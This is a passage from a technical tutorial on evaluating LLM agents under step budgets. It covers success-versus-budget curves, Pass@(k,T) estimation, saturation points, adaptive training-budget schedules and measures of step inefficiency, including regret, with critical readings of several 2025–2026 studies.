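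A tight budget can also change which policy is optimal, because the policy with the fewest expected steps is not always the one most likely to finish in time. The reliable eight-step route has a lower expected length than the four-step shortcut, on which each move fails with probability 0.6. With B = 6, the reliable route can never succeed, while the shortcut succeeds about 18% of the time. With B = 8, the reliable route always succeeds, while the shortcut succeeds only 41% of the time.

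### Success as a function of the budget

Since the success rate depends on B, a single figure tells only part of the story. A fuller description is the curve S(B), the share of runs that succeed within B steps. For the two agents on the reliable grid, the curves are simple steps:

| Budget B | 7 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct agent | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wandering agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

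The direct agent has a higher success rate than the wandering agent at B = 12 (0.6 to 0) but a lower one at B = 20 (0.6 to 1.0). Both rankings are correct. The direct agent is quick but sometimes gets stuck, while the wandering agent is slow but dependable, and the choice of budget determines which of these traits the score reflects.

If the agent behaves the same way whatever the budget, one set of long runs is enough to draw the whole curve of success rate against budget. The evaluator runs every task at the largest budget, records the step at which each run succeeds, and counts how many succeeded by step 8, by step 12 and so on. This curve can never fall, because a run that has succeeded by step 8 has also succeeded by step 12.

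A real agent's success rate can keep rising over a wide range of step caps. *IterResearch* (2025) tested a web-research agent on 200 BrowseComp questions with caps from 2 to 2,048 turns. Accuracy rose from 5.5% to 50.1%, most steeply between 16 and 128 turns. A benchmark with a cap of 16 turns would therefore have reported much lower accuracy for the same agent than one with a cap of 128.

### Several attempts, each with its own budget

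An evaluator can also limit the number of attempts, since an agent that fails once may succeed on a second try. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines Pass@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each may take at most T steps, where T is the budget B.

To estimate it, the evaluator makes n runs with the same budget, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate is

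Pass@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The fraction is the probability that k runs drawn without replacement from the n are all failures. Six of the direct agent's ten runs with B = 12 succeed, so n = 10 and c = 6. The estimate is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6 for one attempt, 1 − 6/45 ≈ 0.87 for two, and 1 − 4/120 ≈ 0.97 for three. This formula is correct on average. Squaring the observed failure rate, which would give 0.84 for two attempts, underestimates the success probability on average.

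More attempts cannot make up for a budget that is too small. The wandering agent with B = 12 has c = 0, so its score is zero for every k. A bigger budget can replace more attempts when the agent recovers from setbacks, but not when it gets stuck. Suppose an evaluator has 16 steps in total. On the slippery grid, two attempts of 8 steps succeed about 31% of the time, while a single attempt of 16 steps almost never fails. For the direct agent on the reliable grid, two attempts of 8 steps give 0.87 and one attempt of 16 steps gives only 0.6, because the extra steps are useless once the agent begins to loop.

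The measure also assumes that something can recognise the successful run among the k. Automatic tests can do this for a program, but a user with eight different answers to a factual question may have no way to tell which is right. Repeated attempts are unsuitable for a task such as a bank transfer, where each attempt could move money.

### Problems that an agent solves only after training

Zhai and colleagues used the measure to ask whether reinforcement learning lets an agent solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The earlier studies of mathematical reasoning that they cite found that it improved reliability. The trained model did better when both models had a few attempts, but the untrained one caught up when both had many.

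Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, learned from the same 200 questions, one by imitating expert solutions and the other by reinforcement learning with a reward only for a correct final answer. The test had three groups of 100 problems each. The mathematics problems allowed no tools and served as a control. The comparison questions required two independent searches. The "bridge" questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Each search covered ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. The models made 64 runs per question at each of five search budgets (0, 1, 2, 3 and 5).

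With 64 attempts and five searches each, the original model solved 77 bridge questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81, and the model trained by imitation solved 73. The reinforcement learning model solved five questions that the original never had and failed one that the original had solved. It also gained five and lost one on the comparison questions. In mathematics, it gained three problems and lost three.

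The original model was slightly ahead on the bridge questions with a single attempt, 36.3% to 33.5%. The trained model overtook it at around four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. This reverses the earlier pattern in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that training extended what the agent can do. In all five newly solved bridge problems, the original model found the linking fact in its first search but failed to use it properly in the second.

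The numbers are too small to support that conclusion strongly. If each problem solved by only one model were equally likely to have been solved by either, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. In the mathematics control, each model solved three problems that the other did not, which suggests how many such problems can appear without any real difference between the models. "Never solved" also means only that 64 attempts failed, and an agent with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail 64 times in a row more often than not. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger. On the bridge questions, nine problems were solved only by the model trained with reinforcement learning and one only by the model trained by imitation. But this compares only one trained model of each kind, so training them again might change the figures.

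Some of the successes may not depend on the searches. With no searches allowed, the imitation-trained model still solved 67% of the comparison questions within 64 attempts. A question that asks which of two people was born first has two plausible answers, so enough guesses will include the right one.

The results also indicate that many of the bridge questions have a goal distance of less than two searches. With a budget of one search, the original model solved 67 of the 100 questions at least once, and with no search it solved three, although Zhai and colleagues argue that no amount of repetition can make up for a missing second search. The model may sometimes have found the second paragraph directly or supplied a missing fact from memory. The two-search solution therefore gives only an upper bound on d.

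### Can a larger budget lower the success rate?

Zhai and colleagues offer a proof that Pass@(k,T) never falls as either k or T grows. For T, they argue that a run that succeeds within two searches is also valid under a limit of five, so every success under a smaller budget also counts under a larger one.

Their own measurements contradict this. On the comparison questions, the original model's single-attempt success rate was 27.7% with one search allowed, 31.6% with two, 20.1% with three and 18.6% with five. Each figure averages 6,400 runs, so random variation would account for only about half a point of the 13-point drop between two searches and five.

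The proof holds for a fixed collection of runs, but the experiment made new runs for every budget. The proof applies to these only if the agent behaves the same way under both limits until it reaches the smaller one, and if the smaller limit merely stops the run. The system prompt did not mention a limit, so the agent was probably not pacing itself. More likely, the limit changed how runs ended. If an agent has to answer once its searches are used up, a limit of two makes it answer while the right paragraphs are in its context. With a limit of five, it can keep searching, collect irrelevant material and abandon the correct answer.

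*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found similar losses when it gave agents increasing budgets of text to work through. The agents answered some questions correctly with a short budget but wrongly with a longer one, as the accumulated history interfered with their reasoning.

The best achievable success rate never falls as the interaction budget B grows, because an ideal agent can ignore steps it doesn't need, but a real agent's success rate can fall if a larger budget changes how it behaves. An evaluator who wants to plot success rate against budget therefore has to run the agent separately at each budget, unless there is good reason to think the limit doesn't affect its behaviour.

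### Telling the agent its budget

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of capping an agent's budget from the effect of telling the agent about the cap. The agents repaired faulty programs under a token cap that allowed roughly two attempts. The main comparison covered 136 tasks, each run four times per condition.

Without a cap, the agent fixed 73.5% of the programs. An unannounced cap reduced this to 53.5%. Success was 57.9% when the prompt announced the cap, and 60.7% when it instead contained a placebo, an irrelevant sentence of similar length saying that the task was one of a batch. The agent gained nothing from the information about the budget. Adding any sentence seems to have helped, although Nabi and colleagues tried only one placebo sentence and cannot rule out an effect of its wording.

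The result applies to tokens, which a model cannot easily count as it writes. Tool calls and turns are easier to track. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), web-search agents that could see how many tool calls they had left changed strategy depending on the number, and did better than agents that could not see it. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict how much more they would need to finish, and found a correlation of only about 0.35 between task performance and prediction accuracy.

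### Trained agents with tight budgets

If the best action depends on the number of steps left, an agent trained with a single large budget may learn habits that only help when the budget is large. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested this on four tasks. FrozenLake is a grid with holes to avoid and a limit of 70 moves. DeepCoder-MT gives the agent 10 turns to submit a program, see the test results and revise it. BFCL requires calls to software tools within 24 turns, and InterCode-SQL requires database queries within 10.

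They compared language models before and after reinforcement learning at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the maximum budget. The score was the chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and the prompt stated the total number of turns and the number left. For a model with 4 billion parameters trained with GRPO, an algorithm that reinforces the runs that do better than others at the same task, the lead over the untrained model in percentage points was:

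| Task | 25% of budget | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | −1.6 | +6.0 | +9.4 | +10.8 |
| DeepCoder-MT | −4.8 | +4.5 | +8.7 | +10.7 |
| BFCL | −0.5 | +2.0 | +5.8 | +3.8 |
| InterCode-SQL | 0.0 | +3.4 | +5.6 | +12.5 |

At a quarter of the budget, training no longer helped. At the same budget, it made a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, worse on all four tasks, with the largest drop, 11.3 points, on DeepCoder-MT.

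If a small budget made tasks impossible, all agents would score near zero and any difference between them would be hidden. Zhu and colleagues therefore calculated a ceiling for each budget, which is the share of tasks a perfect agent could finish. For FrozenLake, they found the shortest path on every map and counted the maps with d ≤ B. For BFCL, they used the lengths of the annotated solutions. In the other two tasks, a single perfect submission is enough, so the ceiling is 100% at any budget. The ceiling fell for FrozenLake and BFCL, but both models remained well below it. Annotated BFCL solutions may be longer than the shortest ones, so the true BFCL ceiling may be higher than estimated, which would put the models even further below it.

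To find out why the lead disappears, Zhu and colleagues compared single actions from the trained and untrained 4-billion-parameter models. They put both models in the same situations, sampled 16 actions from each and scored them. FrozenLake is small enough that they could calculate exactly how good each move was, given the turns left. In DeepCoder-MT, the score was the share of tests that the submitted program passed. The trained model's actions scored higher on average in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT ones.

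The results were different after mistakes. The trained model gave the better next action in 65.7% of cases when the researchers inserted a bad move, and in 67.3% when they damaged the program. When runs continued from such a point, it succeeded in 51.3% of them on FrozenLake and 38.5% on DeepCoder-MT, compared with 38.6% and 22.9% for the untrained model. Its actions also compared better late in a run than early on.

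Training had thus made the agent better at recovering from errors, but not at avoiding them. Recovery takes steps, so the improvement shows up only when the budget is large enough. This may even be a sensible adaptation on DeepCoder-MT, where an agent with ten submissions can start with a rough draft and use the test results to fix it. The first draft matters much more when the agent has only two or three submissions. The evidence is limited because Zhu and colleagues could score single actions on only two tasks, and they describe the inserted errors as stand-ins for the ones that agents make naturally.

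The training algorithm also matters. Two other algorithms, GiGPO and PPO, give the model more detailed feedback on individual steps than GRPO does. On FrozenLake, the 4-billion-parameter models trained with them still led the untrained model by about eight points at a quarter of the budget. On DeepCoder-MT, they fell behind the untrained model, as the GRPO version had. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging single steps in realistic tasks.

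### Training with mixed budgets

The proposed remedy, BudgetMix, varies the budget during training. For each task, it randomly picks one of ten turn limits, from 10% to 100% of the maximum. The prompt gives the limit and the number of turns left, and a run that uses up its turns without success receives no reward. The rest of the training stays the same.

When tested with 25% of the turns, BudgetMix scored on average 7.5 points higher than training at the full budget across the four tasks, both model sizes and all three algorithms. The average advantage was 5.3 points at 50%, 4.0 at 75% and a little over 1 at 100%. BudgetMix did worse in only two of the 24 comparisons at the full budget, by 0.3 points at most. With BudgetMix, the quality of single actions no longer declined during training.

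Agents may adapt better to different budgets if training runs can continue past the limit, with no reward for doing so, than if every run stops there. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, compared ten ways of rewarding agents trained with varied budgets. One method stopped each run at the limit, much as BudgetMix does. Another let the run continue past the limit but then gave it a reward of zero, even if it had completed the task. Across eight experiments with coding tasks and a grid world, the first method fell short of the best result at each budget by 7.56 points on average and the second by 3.33. Only runs that continue past the limit supply examples of the behaviour to discourage, but stopping at the limit makes training faster.

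In the same experiments, Lamb and colleagues told every agent its total and remaining budget at each turn. Agents trained only on task success spent about the same amount whatever the budget was. Agents trained with penalties for overspending generally used fewer steps when the budget was smaller.

They also did more in each step. On AppWorld, where agents complete everyday requests by writing code that operates simulated apps, the agents trained with these penalties made about 1.9 app calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. Agents trained on success alone made about one call per step at every budget. A limit on steps thus encourages larger macro actions, which let an agent take fewer steps without making fewer calls.

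## The point where a larger budget stops helping

The *saturation point* is the budget beyond which a given policy's success rate on a given set of tasks no longer rises noticeably. Unlike goal distance, it depends on the agent as well as the tasks. On the reliable grid, the goal distance is d = 8 for any agent, but the direct agent saturates at 8 steps and the wandering agent at 16. The success rate at saturation is a separate measure, and is 60% for the direct agent and 100% for the wandering agent.

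### Estimating the saturation point from success rates

Zhai and colleagues, who introduced Pass@(k,T), also give a formula for the saturation point. If S(B) is the success rate with budget B, and ε is the smallest improvement that counts, then

B_sat = min{B : S(B + 1) − S(B) < ε}.

The saturation point is the smallest budget B at which one more step adds less than ε to the success rate S(B). In the experiments by Zhai and colleagues, a step is a search, and S(B) is the share of questions that the agent answers correctly at least once in 64 runs. On the bridge questions, the original model's success rate was 67% with one search, 76% with two, 76% with three and 77% with five. With ε = 0.02, it saturates at two searches, because the second search adds nine points and the third adds none. The model trained by reinforcement learning also saturates at two, but at a higher success rate. Zhai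 and colleagues conclude that training made chains of two searches succeed more often but did not teach the agent to make longer chains.

The saturation point depends on ε. The model trained by imitation saturates at three searches with ε = 0.02 and at two with ε = 0.05. With ε = 0.01, the paper lists saturation points of three searches for the original and reinforcement learning models and more than five for the imitation model. These figures do not match the formula, which gives two for the original and reinforcement learning models and three for the imitation model when applied to the paper's own success rates.

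Sampling noise can also make an agent appear to saturate too early, because the formula stops at the first small increase, which may come from a single unlucky measurement. With 100 bridge questions, a threshold of 0.02 is two questions, and whether an agent solves a very hard question even once in 64 runs is partly luck. The reinforcement learning model scored 80% with two searches, 78% with three and 81% with five, and these differences are probably noise.

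The formula also fails when success rises in jumps or very gradually. The direct agent on the grid never succeeds with a budget of 0 or 1, so the formula puts its saturation point at 0. The *IterResearch* agent gained 44.6 percentage points between 2 and 2,048 turns. Even if all of that gain had come between 16 and 128 turns, it would have averaged only 0.4 points per turn, below every threshold that Zhai and colleagues used.

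A safer definition is the smallest budget that no larger tested budget beats by ε or more. This gives budgets of 8 and 16 for the two grid agents and leaves the bridge-question results at ε = 0.02 unchanged. The definition still requires enough runs to separate real gains from noise, and it cannot rule out a gain beyond the largest budget tested.

### Agents that stop before the budget runs out

A success rate can level off because more steps would not help, or because the agent does not take them. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* gives an example of the second case. It tested the language model Gemini-2.5-Pro on BrowseComp questions using ReAct, a standard loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The agent had one tool for searching and one for opening web pages, and the cap applied to each separately.

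| Cap per tool | Accuracy | Average searches | Runs that reached the search cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 9.2% |
| 50 | 12.4% | 14.0 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 0% |

No run reached the cap of 100 searches, so a higher cap would have made no difference to this agent. It stopped because it had settled on an answer or concluded that it was stuck. The plateau therefore reflects when the agent chooses to stop, and a fifteenth or fiftieth search might still be useful.

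Showing the agent a running count of its remaining calls raised accuracy at the 100-call cap to 14.6%, and accuracy kept rising with larger budgets. The researchers also built BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), which combines this count with planning and checks on proposed answers. On a Chinese version of the benchmark, the ReAct agent scored 30.7% at every cap of 30 or more. BATS rose from 29.8% with a cap of 3 to 37.4% with a cap of 200, even when it stopped at the first answer that passed its checks. Both used the same underlying model, so the saturation point depends on the harness as well as the model.

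The limit of 100 calls is not general either. On 500 software-repair tasks, another Gemini model without the running count solved 36.8% with 50 tool calls, 53.2% with 60 and 63.0% with 70. Its success rate was still rising steeply. An evaluator who reports a plateau should also report how many runs reached the cap. If almost none did, the plateau occurred because the agent tended to stop before using its full budget.

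### Training budgets that only rise

During training, the budget affects which policy the agent learns, and a large budget can hurt performance. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer questions by searching. With a limit of 10 turns, the agent improved quickly at first, but its performance soon collapsed. With a limit of 5, training was stable but performance plateaued.

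Their remedy, ScalingInter-RL, starts with a small limit and raises it in phases, so the agent learns to solve easy tasks in a few turns before it is allowed more turns to explore. On the search questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.3% with this schedule and 34.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning. TTI (Test-Time Interaction), the method in *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), also lengthens runs as training proceeds. It raises the limit by multiples of the starting value, so a starting value of 10 would give limits of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to a maximum.

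A budget that is too large for training may still be useful at test time, because a trained agent can use turns that an untrained agent may waste. Xi and colleagues found that all the models they tested, including those trained with the rising schedule, did better with more turns at test time.

*Long-MDR* applied a rising schedule to much longer runs. A comparison run capped at 75 tool-use turns from the start had about the same early scores as a run capped at 25, and its scores later fell. The larger cap let each run use more resources but brought no early benefit. It may not have caused the later fall, however, because the comparison run also relied on guidance from a stronger model, which the final method switches off after a short warm-up.

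Rising schedules require someone to choose the maximum budget in advance. If that maximum is well above the saturation point, the last part of training uses extra steps that bring no improvement, and the schedule cannot lower the budget again.

### Setting the budget from successful runs

*Elastic Horizon* replaces the fixed schedule with a controller that can raise or lower the budget. To look for saturation, the researchers first trained separate models at fixed budgets from 10 to 80 steps. On AppWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from about 17% at 10 steps to about 60% at 30. Budgets from 30 to 60 steps gave similar results. On BFCL, the plateau ran from 20 to 50 steps.

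Each point in these sweeps is a different trained policy, so the plateau describes a training method rather than a single agent. The results at the largest budgets are also uncertain because, according to the paper, both benchmarks stop runs at 50 steps. If that limit applied during the sweeps, budgets of 60 and 80 allowed no more steps than a budget of 50.

The controller updates the budget after each training step:

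1. It records the lengths of the successful runs and keeps the latest 100.
2. Once it has at least 20 lengths, it finds their 90th percentile, the length that 90% of the successful runs do not exceed.
3. It adds some headroom, 10 steps by default, so that the agent can attempt slightly longer solutions. The result is the target, which must lie between 5 and 50.
4. It moves the budget part of the way to the target, using the rule new budget = (1 − α) · old budget + α · target. The smoothing factor α is 0.1 by default.

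Basing the budget on the 90th percentile of successful run lengths is a compromise between the median, which would cut off many runs that could succeed, and the maximum, which could depend on a single wasteful run. Halfway through training on AppWorld, the median successful run took 14 steps, the 90th percentile was 37.2 and the longest run took 50.

Suppose the current budget is 50, the 90th percentile is 18 and the headroom is 5. The target is 18 + 5 = 23, and the new budget is

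0.9 · 50 + 0.1 · 23 = 47.3.

If the percentile stays at 18, the next budget is about 44.9. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 23.

The paper's detailed algorithm rounds each new budget down to a whole number. If a program stored the rounded value, a budget of 15 with a target of 20 would increase to 15.5, be rounded back down to 15 and stay there. The program can avoid this by keeping the fraction between updates and rounding only when a run starts.

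The researchers compared the controller with two fixed budgets and with their own versions of the rising schedules. The scores are average success rates over eight runs per task, in percent:

| Training budget | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5 | 66.9 | 56.6 | 68.8 |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1 | 60.4 | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| TTI | 37.3 | 55.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
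| ScalingInter-RL | 36.2 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 70.2 |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5 | 71.6 | 77.9 | 73.6 |

The controller came first in every column. With the smaller model, its lead over the better rising schedule was 2.2 points on AppWorld and 2.5 on BFCL, about the same as the standard deviation between repeated training runs. With the larger model, its lead on AppWorld was 10 points, but the researchers trained that model only once per method. The table also omits the most obvious baseline, a fixed budget of 30, which the sweeps suggest would do well on both benchmarks.

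The controller also saved computation. With the larger model on AppWorld, it used 25% fewer tokens per training step than the fixed budget of 50 midway through training, and 11% fewer than the alternative with the highest token use at the end. With the smaller model, it reached a success rate of 50% after 36.3 million tokens, 28% fewer than the 50.2 million the fixed budget needed. By the time each method reached its best score, the controller had used only 6% fewer tokens, and the best scores were almost equal, at 56.9% and 56.5%.

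### Tasks that never enter the record of successes

The controller learns only from successful runs, and no successful run can be longer than the current budget, so this censoring limits what it can learn. With the default settings, the target can exceed the budget by at most 10 steps, so the budget can rise by at most one step per update. It rises only if the 90th percentile is within 10 steps of the budget.

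Suppose an agent can solve half of its tasks in 8 to 12 steps and the other half in 60, and the controller may set budgets up to 100. If training starts with a budget of 15, only the short tasks succeed. The 90th percentile of successful episode lengths is about 12, so the budget moves towards 22. It stays there because the long tasks always fail and their lengths are never recorded. If training starts with a budget of 80, both kinds of task succeed, the percentile is 60 and the budget settles near 70. The same agent and tasks thus lead to two different budgets, with success rates of 50% and 100%.

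The paper partly addresses this by adding headroom to the budget. Without headroom, the budget on AppWorld shrank to 6.8 steps and the success rate was only 15.4%. With 10 steps of headroom, the budget can grow if the tasks cover a gradual range of lengths, because each increase allows slightly longer successes. But in the example, going from 12 steps to 60 would take 48 steps of headroom.

The researchers also started the controller from budgets of 10 and 50 and report that both runs ended within the plateau. This is evidence that the starting point matters little on AppWorld. The budget was capped at 50, so these runs do not show what would happen with a separate group of much longer tasks. Even on AppWorld, the default settings gave a final budget of 28.1, just below the plateau's lower edge of 30, and the budget's standard deviation over the last 50 training steps was 12.8.

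The amount of headroom had a large and irregular effect. Success rates were 12.1%, 39.5%, 25.9% and 33.1% with headroom of 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps. The paper describes the gaps between neighbouring settings as comparable to the variation between repeated runs, but the standard deviation it reports for the default setting is only 2.4 points. Headroom of 10 and 15 led to nearly the same final budget, 28.1 and 28.7, but success rates almost 14 points apart, so a suitable final budget is evidently not enough to ensure good training.

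The paper acknowledges that a single budget for all tasks may cut hard ones short, and suggests using the lengths of failed runs as well as successful ones. A more direct check would be to give a small share of training runs a much larger budget. If some of them succeed well beyond the current limit, the limit is too low. A rising schedule provides a similar check automatically, because the budget rises to its maximum even if the agent has had no long successes.

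### When longer training examples make agents persist too long

The length of the examples an agent learns from can also affect how long it keeps working. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to type commands into a computer terminal by imitating about 59,000 runs by a stronger model. For each version, they kept only about the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of every run, which limited the training text but not the number of steps the agent could take. They then gave each trained model eight attempts at every task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark.

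| Tokens kept per example | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Training time, hours | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |

Overall performance levelled off at 12,000 tokens because later gains and losses on individual tasks nearly cancelled out. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, 11 tasks gained 18 successes and 13 tasks lost 19. One of the largest gains, from three successes in eight to seven in eight, was on a task to modernise an old Fortran program, where the first build always fails and the agent has to repair it. Longer examples include more of what the stronger model did after something had gone wrong.

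The same persistence became a problem on some tasks that the agent had already learned to solve from shorter examples. The model trained on 8,000 tokens completed a text-editor task in five of eight attempts, with an average of 13.0 turns per run. The 16,000-token model completed it in three, with an average of 23.1 turns. On a web-scraping task, successes fell from eight to five. In some of the failures, the agent wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem and then broke the script while trying to fix it.

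The models do not move steadily from too little persistence to too much as the token budget grows. The 12,000-token model did worse than the 16,000-token model on both of these tasks, with one and three successes. On the text-editor task, the 4,000-token model had the longest runs, at 28.3 turns. Dang and colleagues note that differences of one or two successes in eight attempts may be noise. Successful runs averaged 10.8 turns at 12,000 tokens and 12.7 at 16,000, but some of that increase may come from success on tasks that need more turns.

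A task to repair a software installation shows the wasted steps more clearly. The 16,000-token model solved it in all eight attempts, taking an average of 17.5 turns. Dang and colleagues trained another model in two stages, first on 8,000 tokens of every example and then on 16,000 tokens of half of the long examples, chosen because the first-stage model predicted their later parts best. The resulting model also solved the task every time, but averaged 9.9 turns.

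## Steps actually taken and the inefficiency gap

An agent can take 9 steps on one attempt at a task and 14 on the next, because the environment's responses or the agent's actions are partly random. The effective horizon L is therefore a random quantity whose distribution depends on the policy, the task and the budget B. Let T be the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal with no limit on steps, with T infinite if it would never reach it. If the agent does not give up, L = min(T, B).

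With B = 20, a run of length 20 may have succeeded on the last permitted move or been censored, so an evaluator has to record each run's length, whether it succeeded and what ended it.

### Three averages of the same runs

In ten runs on the reliable grid with B = 20, the direct agent succeeds six times in 8 steps and loops until the cap four times, for a total of 128 steps. The wandering agent succeeds ten times in 16 steps, for a total of 160. Reasonable averages of these runs disagree about which agent is more economical:

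| Measure at B = 20 | Direct agent | Wandering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean steps, all runs | 12.8 | 16 |
| Mean steps, successful runs only | 8 | 16 |
| Expected steps to a first success, with restarts | 21.3 | 16 |

The mean over all runs is the cost of one attempt, whether or not it works. The mean over successful runs is the length of an attempt that works. The restart figure is the cost of getting the task done if the agent begins again after every failure. With success rate p, an agent fails (1 − p)/p times on average before it succeeds, so

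expected steps = mean length of a success + (1 − p)/p · mean length of a failure.

For the direct agent, this is 8 + (0.4/0.6) · 20 ≈ 21.3. Dividing the total number of steps by the number of successes gives the same result, 128/6. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) use this estimate in *COCO* to compare numerical optimisation programs, which often stop before reaching the required accuracy. The estimate is undefined if no run succeeds and unreliable if few do. Hansen and colleagues note that 4 successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from none at the 5% level.

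The restart figure also depends on when the failed runs end. If the evaluator stopped every run after 8 steps, the direct agent's ten runs would total 80 steps and its restart figure would fall to 13.3 steps per success, even though its behavior had not changed. That is better than the wandering agent's 16 with the longer cap. Hansen and colleagues warn that restart estimates may not reflect real performance when the benchmark imposes the step limit. The estimates also do not suit tasks such as bank transfers, which an agent cannot safely repeat.

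The mean over all runs also depends on the cap. Raising B from 20 to 100 increases the direct agent's mean from 12.8 to 44.8 and leaves the wandering agent's at 16. Any cap above 28 reverses their ranking. *EUBRL* (2025), which compares learning algorithms by the steps they need to solve a task, acknowledges that its step limit acts as a penalty for failure and inflates the average.

An agent that fails quickly has a low mean step count, which is 1 if it always gives up after one move. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, averages steps over all runs and counts a crashed run's steps only up to the crash, so an early crash makes an agent look more efficient. A mean over all runs therefore can't be interpreted without the success rate.

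### What happens when evaluators drop the failures

Averaging steps over successful runs alone favours agents that fail on long tasks. Suppose a test has two tasks, with goal distances of 5 and 50. One agent solves both by the shortest route and averages 27.5 steps per success. Another takes 10 steps on the short task and fails the long one, so its average is 10. The second agent appears nearly three times as efficient, although it took twice as many steps on the only task both agents solved.

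Dividing each run's length by a reference length adjusts for task length, but the average still depends on which tasks the agent completes. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, averages this ratio over each agent's completed tasks. OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference, while other agents took about as many as the reference. Operator explored websites extensively, while the others tended to commit to one approach and get stuck. The average excludes runs that get stuck, so the other agents' low ratios may partly reflect which tasks they managed to finish. For three agents, including Operator, failed tasks took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones.

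Coding agents show a similar pattern. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were longer on average than successful ones and varied more in length, with some ending fairly quickly and others going on for a very long time.

Averaging only the successful runs can even make an agent appear to need fewer steps than the optimal policy does. On the slippery grid, the optimal policy needs 10 steps on average. With a budget of B = 10, 68% of its runs succeed, and those runs average 9.1 steps. Counting each failure as 10 steps raises the mean to only 9.4, which is still too low because every failed run would have needed more than 10. The restart formula gives 13.9, which is too high because restarting discards the progress already made. All three estimates approach 10 as the budget grows.

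The median of T is often a better summary. If more than half the runs succeed within the budget, the median does not depend on how long the remaining runs would have taken. It is 8 for the direct agent and 16 for the wandering agent, for any budget of at least 16.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, has methods for censored data. A Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the share of runs in which an event has not yet happened after each step, even if the runs had different caps. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this curve for the time before an agent makes a claim that ends the run, with a cap of 20 steps. The area under the curve up to the cap is the *restricted mean survival time*. For the direct agent, with arrival at the goal as the event, this area is 8 · 1 + 12 · 0.4 = 12.8, which equals the mean over all its runs.

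These methods assume that a censored run could still have succeeded. A run that ended at step 5 with a wrong answer can no longer succeed, so the evaluator should set its T to infinity. Treating it as censored would overestimate the agent's chance of success.

### Difference and ratio

The inefficiency gap is how far the number of steps taken, L, exceeds the goal distance, d, expressed as either the difference L − d or the ratio L/d. In its successful runs, the direct agent has a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. The wandering agent has a difference of 8 and a ratio of 2.

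The ratio L/d is misleading when an agent has a fixed overhead. If an agent always spends 5 steps reading instructions and then acts perfectly, its ratio is 3.5 on a task with d = 2 and 1.05 on a task with d = 100, so it seems more efficient on the long task even though it wastes 5 steps on both. The difference L − d is misleading when waste grows in proportion to the task. An agent that takes two steps for every one it needs has a difference of 2 on the short task and 100 on the long one, although it is equally inefficient on both. Plotting L against d for many tasks separates these patterns, because a fixed overhead shifts the line up and proportional waste makes it steeper.

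Averaging ratios across tasks also needs care because the mean gives each task equal weight, so small mistakes on short tasks, or small errors in their reference lengths, dominate it. Suppose an agent takes 8 steps on a task with d = 2 and 110 on a task with d = 100. Its ratios are 4 and 1.1, with a mean of 2.55, but its total steps are only 1.16 times the total distance.

Neither version of the gap has a finite value if the agent never reaches the goal. On the slippery grid, a lucky run can make the difference negative.

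### The gap as regret

The theory of stochastic shortest path problems measures inefficiency by *regret*. Xu, Wei and Chen (2026), in *OPSRL-SSP*, define a learning agent's regret over K runs as its total cost minus K times the expected cost of the best policy. When each step costs 1, this is

R_K = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K) − K · d.

Dividing the regret by the number of runs, K, gives the average difference between steps taken and goal distance. After ten runs, the wandering agent's regret is 160 − 80 = 80, or 8 per run.

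Under this definition, every run continues until it reaches the goal. Some of the direct agent's runs never end, so its regret is infinite. If we applied the formula to runs capped at 20 steps, we would get 128 − 80 = 48, and the direct agent, which sometimes gets stuck, would seem to have less regret than the agent that always reaches the goal.

A fixed policy's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of runs, while a learning agent can improve. But its early runs have to teach it how the environment works, and this costs steps. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* proves that in the worst case, every learning algorithm has a regret of at least the order of

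M · √(S · A · K),

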